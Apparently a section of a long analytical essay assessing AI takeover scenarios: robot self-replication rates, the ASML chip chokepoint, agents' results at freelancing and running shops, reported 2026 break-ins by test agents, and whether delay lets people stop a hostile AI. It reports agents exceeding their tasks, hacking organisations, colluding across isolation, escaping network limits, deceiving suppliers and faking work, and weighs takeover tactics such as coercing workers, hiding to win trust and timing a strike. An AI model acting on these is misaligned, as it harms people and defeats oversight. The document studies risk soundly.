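Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots. One of Forethought's two estimates of their initial doubling time starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output were buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, so this is too optimistic, but robots could speed up production by running the factories all night. Forethought then allows for superhuman management making everything two to four times as productive, and arrives at a year or less.

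The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and does twice as much per hour would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner normally spreads over about ten years. If the number of robots has to double in a year, the new factory must pay for itself in that year, so its cost per robot rises tenfold. For this reason, Forethought raises the doubling time to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would also do the office work behind each robot. Forethought puts less weight on this method.

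Neither result is very secure. Forethought's main text gives about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, though stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

How the growth rate changes afterwards matters more. In most industries, unit costs fall as cumulative production grows, and Forethought expects robots to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when it wrote, and ten doublings from 100,000 would make about 100 million. How long that takes depends on the initial growth rate and how quickly it rises.

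| Growth rate doubles after every | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3 doublings | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 doubling | 2 years | 4 years |

*AI 2027* is faster than almost all of these, since its zones reach a rate of 12 million robots a year within months. Converting existing factories could explain the difference, because the calculation assumes robots have to build up their own industry.

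Finally, the machines get smaller, because small things can copy themselves faster. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to rebuild an economy and looks at animals with brains instead. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought estimates that the fastest likely doubling time for the machines is days or weeks.

### Why wait for big robots?

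Several readers on LessWrong thought Forethought had underrated biological and molecular manufacturing. One objected to treating animals as a speed limit, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design and a superintelligence could probably improve on it. Another suggested that, instead of building metal robots, an AI could breed a huge mass of something like fruit flies, doubling every one to three days, and have it change into larger working animals as a caterpillar changes into a butterfly. These animals would need no worldwide supply chain and could then build ordinary mines and factories. A third reader thought a superintelligence might need only one laboratory and a few days to start making nanotechnology, in which case most of Forethought's analysis wouldn't matter.

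The readers are right that rats and flies don't set a limit. But an animal's doubling time measures how fast a finished design copies itself, and the AI would first have to develop the design. How long that takes depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, which is disputed. One *AI 2027* author gave this route between a 5% and 50% chance of working within three months. He imagined the AI renting perhaps thousands of laboratories to run the necessary experiments in parallel.

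Other readers thought growth would be slower than Forethought estimated. One pointed out that robot factories need energy and raw materials, and that a sudden jump in demand would raise their prices. Another noted that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. With present panels that takes around a year, but someone replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in a day or two. So the panels limit early growth more than they limit how fast growth could eventually become.

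### Ten years or fifty?

Lee doubts that the growth in robots will start any time soon. He and Cotra disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while he gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Lee expects going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair to take ten to twenty years. This is no slower than the first row of the table, which starts from 100,000 robots, so much of his disagreement with the optimists is about when to start counting. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands. Lee answers that these don't count because they break down too often and lack anything like a human hand, with its many touch sensors and precise movements.

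Lee's point about breakdowns is stronger than his point about clumsy hands. A robot with clumsy hands could still do a lot if somebody fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs, as Lee suggests. But wear is a conversion loss that recurs each time robots earn the money for more robots. In Forethought's simplest calculation, a robot takes five months to earn the cost of another. If robots wore out after three months, their number would shrink however clever the AI controlling them was.

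Cotra's main answer is that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, an AI good enough to control them would find many robots already in production. She thinks self-driving cars were also held back mostly by software. Lee draws the opposite lesson from self-driving cars, since Waymo now has the software but still needs years to build its fleet and get permission to operate it. He also points to the delivery robots that the company Starship runs on pavements, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier and needed no major breakthrough, yet still aren't everywhere.

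The delivery robots are weak evidence about an AI's own supply chain, because delivering lunch earns far less than making AI chips. Waymo is a better example because it has working software and a large market but still has to wait for factories and regulators.

Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that a more general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer depends on how much of the industry people automate before the takeover, so an AI that seized power early would have to rely on trial and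 error.

Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. If today's AI systems need 30 million workers, automating 99% of the work would still leave 300,000 of them, some in awkward places such as a particular mine in Chile. Cotra is interested in when the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then find enough people to bribe or coerce.

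### The chokepoint at ASML

Chip plants print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this for the most advanced chips. To produce more of these chips than existing machines can print, an AI would have to get more machines from ASML or find another way to make the chips.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought post, Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. He accepts that no country can make advanced chips by itself, and that without trade the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned. But he thinks a country might tolerate this, because even if ending trade temporarily cut every country's output to a third, an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon make up the loss.

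In the comments, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse to work with the first company to build a superintelligence unless it received a large share of the profits. If ASML didn't like the offer, it could wait six months and deal with a rival. The *AI 2027* author who had defended the nanotechnology route replied that the AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers to switch customers and then build its own machines in under six months.

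Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML expects it and keeps important knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML had equipped its factories with many years of the suppliers' output. He conceded that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leading company could keep anyone else from building a superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, and he called this the strongest argument against him.

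The main obstacle to copying ASML would be the repeated making and testing of parts, rather than money or thinking time. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) estimates that ASML spent about $30 billion and 300,000 employee-years on research from 2000 to 2024. OpenBrain spends more than $30 billion on compute in 2026 alone, and its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking at 50 times human speed, would get through 300,000 years of thought in about a week. But ASML's staff also spent those years building and testing parts, which the copies can't do by thinking faster.

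The AI might also do without ASML's machines. In another online discussion, someone suggested drawing circuits with beams of electrons. The equipment is far easier to build and can draw finer detail, but it is so slow that ordinary manufacturers couldn't afford to use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with it. This would avoid the chokepoint but involve a large conversion loss, which is acceptable only if the AI already has plenty of robots and electricity.

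ASML could probably delay an AI company by months or make it share its profits, but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Sharing profits would hurt the company more than it would hurt a disloyal AI inside it. If Agent-5 wants control of the machines, it may not care which shareholders profit from them.

### A story with the delays left in

Romeo Dean worked on *AI 2027*, but his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, allows much more time for developing chip-making machines and building robots. In 2023, China is about 15 years behind ASML. By copying ASML's machines, hiring its former staff and spending heavily, China advances at twice ASML's historical speed, and later at four times. It still can't mass-produce chips that the United States could make in 2020 until 2027, or use a more advanced process until 2031. San Francisco has only about 10,000 household robots in 2029. By early 2032, China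 has 200 million robots of all kinds, at about $2,000 each, and the United States has 40 million, at $10,000 each.

The story then splits in two, depending on how quickly AI improves after it automates coding in January 2033. In the fast version, an American company discovers a much more efficient kind of AI and has a superintelligence by the end of the summer. China's factories make no difference because everything happens on chips the company already has. People lose control of the AI, which eventually destroys them.

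In the slow version, AI has to learn on the job and takes more than two years to become superintelligent. That gives China time to use its robots to build chip plants and overtake the United States in chip production. The two countries sabotage each other's projects. China builds superintelligence first, in June 2035, and gives it control of nearly a billion robots, whose number then doubles every month. But China's researchers have had time to make the AI do what they want, so there is no AI takeover.

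The author says a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more chips, but makes the AI harder to control, while a slow one favours China and leaves more time for safety work. Physical delays therefore decide which country wins only if software progress is slow enough for them to matter. The author wrote the story in three days and now thinks China will need longer to master chip-making machines than it does in the story.

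A slower path to superintelligence also has a drawback for humans, because it can make the later path to self-sufficiency much shorter. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* arrives when there are few robots and has to organise the build-up itself. In the 2032 story, people build 240 million robots in the two countries before AI can do all of its own programming.

### Does the AI need robots before it takes over?

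In *AI 2027*, people lose their last realistic chance of staying in control in December 2027, before the special economic zones exist. The AI then needs willing officials and investors, who supply the workers. It doesn't kill people on a large scale until 2030, when robots can do the workers' jobs. If the robots took ten years longer, people might live ten years longer without regaining control.

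Cotra likewise says that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would be killing themselves too, but that they might rule the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

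Some people think an AI could survive human extinction with very little preparation. In the discussion about electron beams, the same participant imagined that everyone had died and left one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The AI could collect chips and panels from empty houses, build more robots from spare parts and, over many years, build up a chip industry. A critic objected that the power grid would fail within days, and that unless AI systems had already automated the economy, they might need at least 300 years before they could keep producing robots.

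An AI with its own solar panel could keep running after the grid failed, and solar panels can last thirty years. The more doubtful assumptions are that such a capable AI would fit on one chip and that two robots could repair each other with whatever they found. If both are true, the AI only has to survive and can take centuries to get mines and chip plants running. Otherwise, it has to keep people alive and working until its robots can replace them. It could still take over before then, but only if it could make those people obey.

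## What AI agents have earned or taken so far

AI agents are models that can act through software tools such as a web browser or an email account. Since 2025, several have run shops, attempted freelance jobs and broken into other organisations' computers, but no AI system has run a mine or a chip plant without people. The agents' results show how realistic the first steps in the takeover stories are. So far, agents have been much better at breaking into computers than at making a profit.

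### One freelance job in six

Sable earns some of its money by posing as remote freelancers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of that work real systems can do, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept it and that it is at least as good as the professional's.

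The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced passing work on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus had mostly completed the cheaper jobs. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

The best score has since risen more than sixfold. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes on 15.8% of projects, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Some of the improvement may come from more favourable test conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the spending limit per project has risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent now criticises the work before the first one hands it in. The published table has no score for GPT-6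 Astra, which OpenAI released later, so 15.8% may already be out of date.

### Would the freelance work pay?

The index counts what an agent would earn before running costs. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* gives an average running cost of $2.34 per project at launch. If Manus cost about that much, attempting all 240 projects would have cost about $560, leaving a profit of nearly $1,200.

Fable 5 succeeds on 38 projects. If these were of average value, it would earn about $24,000. Spending up to the $150 limit on every attempt would cost $36,000, for a loss of $12,000. To break even, it could spend an average of about $100 per attempt, or only about $45 if the projects it completed were worth as little as those Manus completed. The Center for AI Safety chose the limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it, but doesn't give the average cost. A much better agent could therefore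 make less profit than a worse one, at least until its running costs fall.

Fable 5 could do far better by accepting only jobs it can finish, since spending $150 to earn $632.60 is profitable. But it would have to identify those jobs in advance, and agents are poor judges even of finished work. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to overrate their own work. It also built an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people had passed it on 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model was crude, but a reviewer would have had to open it to see that.

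Sable couldn't support itself at these pass rates. To pay its yearly GPU bill of about $53 million, it would have to complete roughly 83,000 average freelance jobs. With Fable 5's success rate, it would have to attempt about 526,000, and more than 440,000 clients would get work they wouldn't accept. Few of them would hire it again, and the websites would probably close its accounts. This suggests that an AI would need a high success rate to support itself by freelancing without attracting attention, but it doesn't refute the story, because Sable is supposed to be much more capable than Fable 5.

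The index also doesn't test whether agents can find clients, since agents are given their projects, and it excludes jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. However, the Center for AI Safety found that agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. Longer projects generally pay more, so agents aren't necessarily limited to the lowest-paid work.

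### Shops with an AI in charge

Running a shop is a better test of whether an AI can manage money over time. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI. At first Claudius lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost.

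Newer models did better, though they also had better software and instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Eventually the shop had few losing weeks. Anthropic shows the profits only in a chart and doesn't say whether they include the cost of running the models. The amounts were small. An AI manager that Anthropic had put in charge of Claudius congratulated it on a day with $408.75 in sales, twice the target. People delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything.

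Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee nearly got it to sign an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 law, and another persuaded it that a colleague had become the shop's chief executive. In the takeover stories, AI systems trick people out of their money, but at Anthropic it was mostly people who tricked the AI. An agent that anyone can talk into a bad deal will have trouble keeping a fortune, even if it steals one.

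Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with $100,000 to spend and three human employees. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop took in about $20,000 in its first five months, and the AI model cost about the same. Luna therefore brought in about $1 for every $1 spent on the model, before rent, wages and stock, compared with $4 for every $3 spent on compute in the invented example near the beginning. Rent alone was $7,500 a month, nearly twice the shop's average monthly sales.

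Reports of the total loss disagree. etailment reports just over $60,000 left in the account after five months, but Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports a loss of $62,000 after four. Someone may have mistaken the balance for the loss, but the larger loss fits the costs better. If the balance had fallen by only $40,000 while the shop took in $20,000, Luna would have spent $60,000. Rent would account for $37,500 of that, and the founders told Good Morning America early on that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock. That would leave about $7,500 for three people's wages over five months, unless Andon Labs was paying some of the bills separately.

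An AI-run café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days its AI model fees match or exceed its revenue.

Running a small shop is an odd way for an AI to get rich, because it has to pay rent and hire people to do what it can't. An escaped system would be more likely to sell something online. Models also earn a great deal for the companies that own them, whose revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, but people find the customers and run those businesses. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, said Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

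### A year of selling snacks

Simulations leave out the rent and the difficult employees. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine over a long period. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model complained angrily by email.

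By 2026 the best models could keep operating for a whole simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. In a run where models competed with one another, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. So the friendliness that cost Claudius so much money isn't a permanent obstacle, though a real business that cheated everyone would eventually lose its suppliers.

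At $3 an hour, $11,182 would rent one GPU for about five months. That is very little for a year's trading, but the simulation allows only a vending-machine business, so the result doesn't show how much Opus 5 could earn elsewhere.

Managing several machines is harder. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents run a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. An AI that wanted to make money this way could use such a program too, but its competitors could do the same without paying for the AI.

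### Can an agent copy itself?

An escaped AI also has to keep itself running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models' success rate on some of the tasks needed for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that success in controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in the real world.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks is less alarming if the AI has to complete several in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of five independent steps, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt might cost it money or expose it. At 90% per step, it would complete all five 59% of the time, so fairly modest further progress on each task could greatly improve its overall chance of success. METR's estimate of what rogue systems could earn doesn't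 cover these steps.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test went beyond what they had been asked to do and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

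On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that software planted by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. Agents got into a portal for Medicare, the government health insurance programme, in June, but nobody discovered it until August.

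| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Access to another company's systems |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Access to three organisations, and software running on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal | June | Discovery in August, report to the government in September | Access to the portal |
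| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within five days | Contact with an outside chatbot |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, while Clippy's entire rise takes about a week. The Medicare case took one to three months to discover. Up to four months passed before Anthropic told anyone outside the company about its case, and the public dates don't show when it first noticed.

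The July attack gives some support to Kraus, who doubted that intelligence agencies would keep blaming humans for Sable's attacks. OpenAI identified its own agents as the culprits four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. But OpenAI could examine its agents' activity, whereas an agency investigating an escaped AI might have only the victim's records.

As far as is publicly known, no agent obtained money or computing power it could keep. Mythos 5 came closest, when 15 systems ran its software. Even if each system had contained a good GPU and Mythos 5 had kept them all, it would have had less than 1% of the hardware that Sable starts with after its escape. The agents ran on their developers' machines and depended on them.

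OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted another company's chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most work in which its most capable models used tools.

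The stories assume that an AI could break into well-run organisations and that its owners might not notice for days or weeks. Both have now happened. The evidence is much weaker on whether an AI could turn that access into money or hardware. If METR is right about the motive, the agents at Hugging Face weren't looking for either, so their failure to get them doesn't show that they couldn't have. The break-ins also don't show that the agents could have spent stolen money, passed identity checks or moved themselves onto other machines. The shops and freelance jobs do test whether agents can make money, and the results are poor, but those agents worked openly and mostly within the law, and nobody has a comparable record for an agent that tried to support itself through crime.

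### Tests without safeguards

In September, The Next Web reported that AISI had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In a simulation, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a result that seems to conflict with AISI's. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The tests may be measuring different things, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a more skilled model could score higher even if it attempted fewer. Astra may also have behaved well in OpenAI's test because the situation resembled ones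 OpenAI had trained it to handle. AISI's result probably deserves more weight because OpenAI was testing its own product.

Neither test can show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, with the filters working. But a test without safeguards is more realistic for a model that has been stolen or has escaped with its own weights, because it could then run without the developer's filters. A simulated attack still has no real victims who might notice and respond, and it ends when the agent gets in, before it has to turn what it has taken into something it can use.

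## Whether delay would let people stop it

An AI that has broken into a company still has to turn what it took into money and machines. That takes time, and critics of the takeover stories think people could use it to stop the AI. Their argument has four premises: friction makes the AI's resources grow over months or years, growth over that long leaves traces, people who see the traces can act on them, and they will act in time.

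The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. That chance would still remove a good deal of the danger, but it wouldn't justify dismissing the stories.

### How fast would AI spread?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a detailed case for slow growth. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because someone has to turn each new method into products and people then have to change how they work. Electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

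Learning is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars improved through practice, as AlphaZero did. Better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than twenty years, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much each new version could drive.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures can all be right, since a doctor who asks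 a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Hours of use matter for economic growth, but a single answer may be enough to give an AI influence if the person asking sets a country's tariffs.

*AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies already use their own models, and few regulations slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they also accept that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their evidence gives good reason to expect factories and robots to take years, but it has little bearing on how fast an AI could improve inside the company that built it.

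### Would anyone notice?

A long delay helps people only if they have a reasonable chance of noticing something each month. If that chance is 10%, they would catch an AI that needs a week about 2% of the time, one that needs a year 72% of the time, and one that needs 35 months, as Sable does, 97% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the figures for a year and for 35 months fall to 11% and 30%.

The break-ins of 2026 came to light within days or a few months, which suggests a monthly chance of discovery well above 1%. But this estimate includes only the cases that somebody discovered, so it would miss an AI that was better at hiding.

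What the traces reveal also depends on how the AI grows. If it steals money, a bank that finds the money missing knows something is wrong. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see OpenBrain's data centres and later the robot factories, and investors are eager to pay for more, but Agent-5's goals are hard to find out.

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested a test in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a repost of a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The company's staff would ask their AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend against dangerous AI, while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI left out, the AI might be holding back, and the staff could try to train it to stop.

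Kokotajlo doubted that such a gap would alarm enough people. He argued that OpenAI doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend to keep the company from gaining too much power, yet there is no consensus that it is sinister. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that if everyone at OpenBrain were suspicious, they would have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this but expects the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry.

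Davidson's test would be easy to run, but one missing idea is weak evidence because honest advisers miss good ideas too. In the story, the committee has more direct evidence against Agent-4 and still votes to keep using it.

### Defences that improve in the meantime

Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than *AI 2027* predicts, but he accepts its timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

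In the story, the AI kills most people with engineered diseases. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 leaves at most one, so the outbreak wouldn't grow. But this assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that they work independently. Reducing transmission also doesn't help the people whom the AI infects directly.

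Buterin thinks hacking will eventually favour the defender as well, because programmers can use a superhuman bug-finder on their own software before they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to everyone for years and became important defensive tools. But they admit that the early internet had a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

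Buterin wants people to have their own AI systems, running on their own devices, to check what they read and hear for manipulation. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about manipulation and predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests involving donations, because people often give to charity anyway. The result doesn't refute their prediction, but it makes it harder to believe that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion.

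Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is that the hostile AIs would also be building the defences. By 2028 in the story, every leading AI is hostile, and he imagines that they have absorbed or defeated their competitors. They could appear to work hard on safety while neglecting the few projects that would stop them. A friendly AI could build those defences, but Kokotajlo expects that making sure an AI was friendly would set its company back by more than three months, and he fears that even a six-month lag would be fatal.

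Davidson thought six months would matter little if a takeover required years of construction. That is a good objection to any plan that needs robots, but a weaker one to a plan that needs only political influence. Kokotajlo argued that defences against hacking and disease wouldn't be enough to win a war. France might protect its power grid and still face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

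Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival with enough preparation could defeat any particular plan, and that real events would probably be messier than his story. The AI Futures Project also accepts, in a footnote, that defence might be possible if only some AIs are hostile. So the two sides disagree less about whether defences such as air filters would work than about whether anyone trustworthy will be making them. Having more AI companies wouldn't necessarily help, because even hundreds of them would be training their AIs on similar data with similar methods, as another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out, so the AIs could all go wrong in the same way.

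### Would people act in time?

Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. One missing product is weak evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, also complain that governments have done too little to prepare. They want better protection for hospitals, schools and power grids, and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures need money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such restrictions to gain more than a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

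Companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI paused briefly after the July break-in, though it was responding to an obvious attack. The AI Futures Project cites a less encouraging case from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then went back to using it.

Stopping an AI does more harm as people come to depend on it. In MIRI's hospital example, switching the AI off would kill 100 patients a week, so keeping it off for a three-month investigation would kill about 1,300. A hospital might accept that if it had proof of a plot, but it would be unlikely to on a suspicion. An extra year therefore gives investigators more time to find evidence, but they will also need stronger evidence by the end of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that regulators might come too late if people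 adopted AI very quickly, though they hadn't seen such fast adoption in high-stakes work when they wrote.

### Could a hidden AI simply wait?

If an AI could hide safely, a ten-year delay might do it no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could stay hidden. In their view, an AI has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones, and people would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry. This would remove clumsy systems but not one that behaved well to win trust. To catch that kind of system, they rely on developers' ability to examine the inside of a model and to use other AI systems to detect deception. The AI Futures Project compares this to using ordinary computer security against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The precautions work against common criminals, but a skilled and determined enough enemy will get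 round them.

Waiting is still dangerous for the AI, even if nobody suspects it. Its developer may retrain or replace it, and a competitor may release something better. A September 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum modeled this dilemma in a simple way. An AI has a probability *P* of defeating humanity, which rises as it prepares. If it succeeds, it must then fight every other AI that wants something different. If there are *N* equally strong AIs, including itself, its overall chance of winning is *P*/*N*.

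Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half every year. After about six and a half years, *P* reaches 100%. By then there are about 15 AIs, so the overall chance is nearly 7%. The AI does better by waiting until then, but further delay only adds rivals. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance never rises above the original 1%, and it should attack immediately.

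The AIs that improve slowly therefore have the least reason to be patient. The essay predicts that many would make hopeless attacks, which would warn people about the rest. Rivals also make an AI less careful. It would prefer a plan with a 50% chance of success to a certain one if the number of AIs would more than double before the certain plan was ready. However, an AI might stage a smaller attack, killing hundreds or thousands of people, to frighten the world into slowing its rivals' development.

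In the model, every AI wants everything for itself and gains nothing by behaving well. An AI that expected a tolerable future without a fight wouldn't stake it on a 1% chance. The essay also treats two versions of the same AI as enemies if their goals differ even slightly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids that problem by designing Agent-5 to share its goals, so it can accept being replaced. The retraining threat is most serious for an AI that can't influence its successor.

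### Do rivals protect people?

More AIs could mean more takeover attempts, even if each AI obeys its owner. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* asks how long it would take for someone to tell an AI to hide, improve itself and seize control. Rival AIs make people safer only if they hinder each other more than they add to the danger.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that delay would let people stop a takeover, because AIs that plan to destroy each other can't cooperate for long. In its example, two AIs each score 50 if both wait. If one strikes first, it scores 51 and its victim scores 10, and if both strike, each scores 20. Each AI does better by striking whatever the other does, so they fight. But on these figures, striking an AI that is willing to wait gains only one point. If a surprise attack had even a 4% chance of turning into an open fight worth 20 to each side, an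 AI that trusted the other to wait would do better to wait too.

AIs with different goals might also agree to share. One commenter imagined an AI that wants red paperclips agreeing with one that wants blue paperclips to make 70% red and 30% blue. Another thought this was naive, since human superpowers can't guarantee peace by signing a contract. Finnveden, discussing Buterin's essay, thought that if all the superintelligences were hostile, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide what they won.

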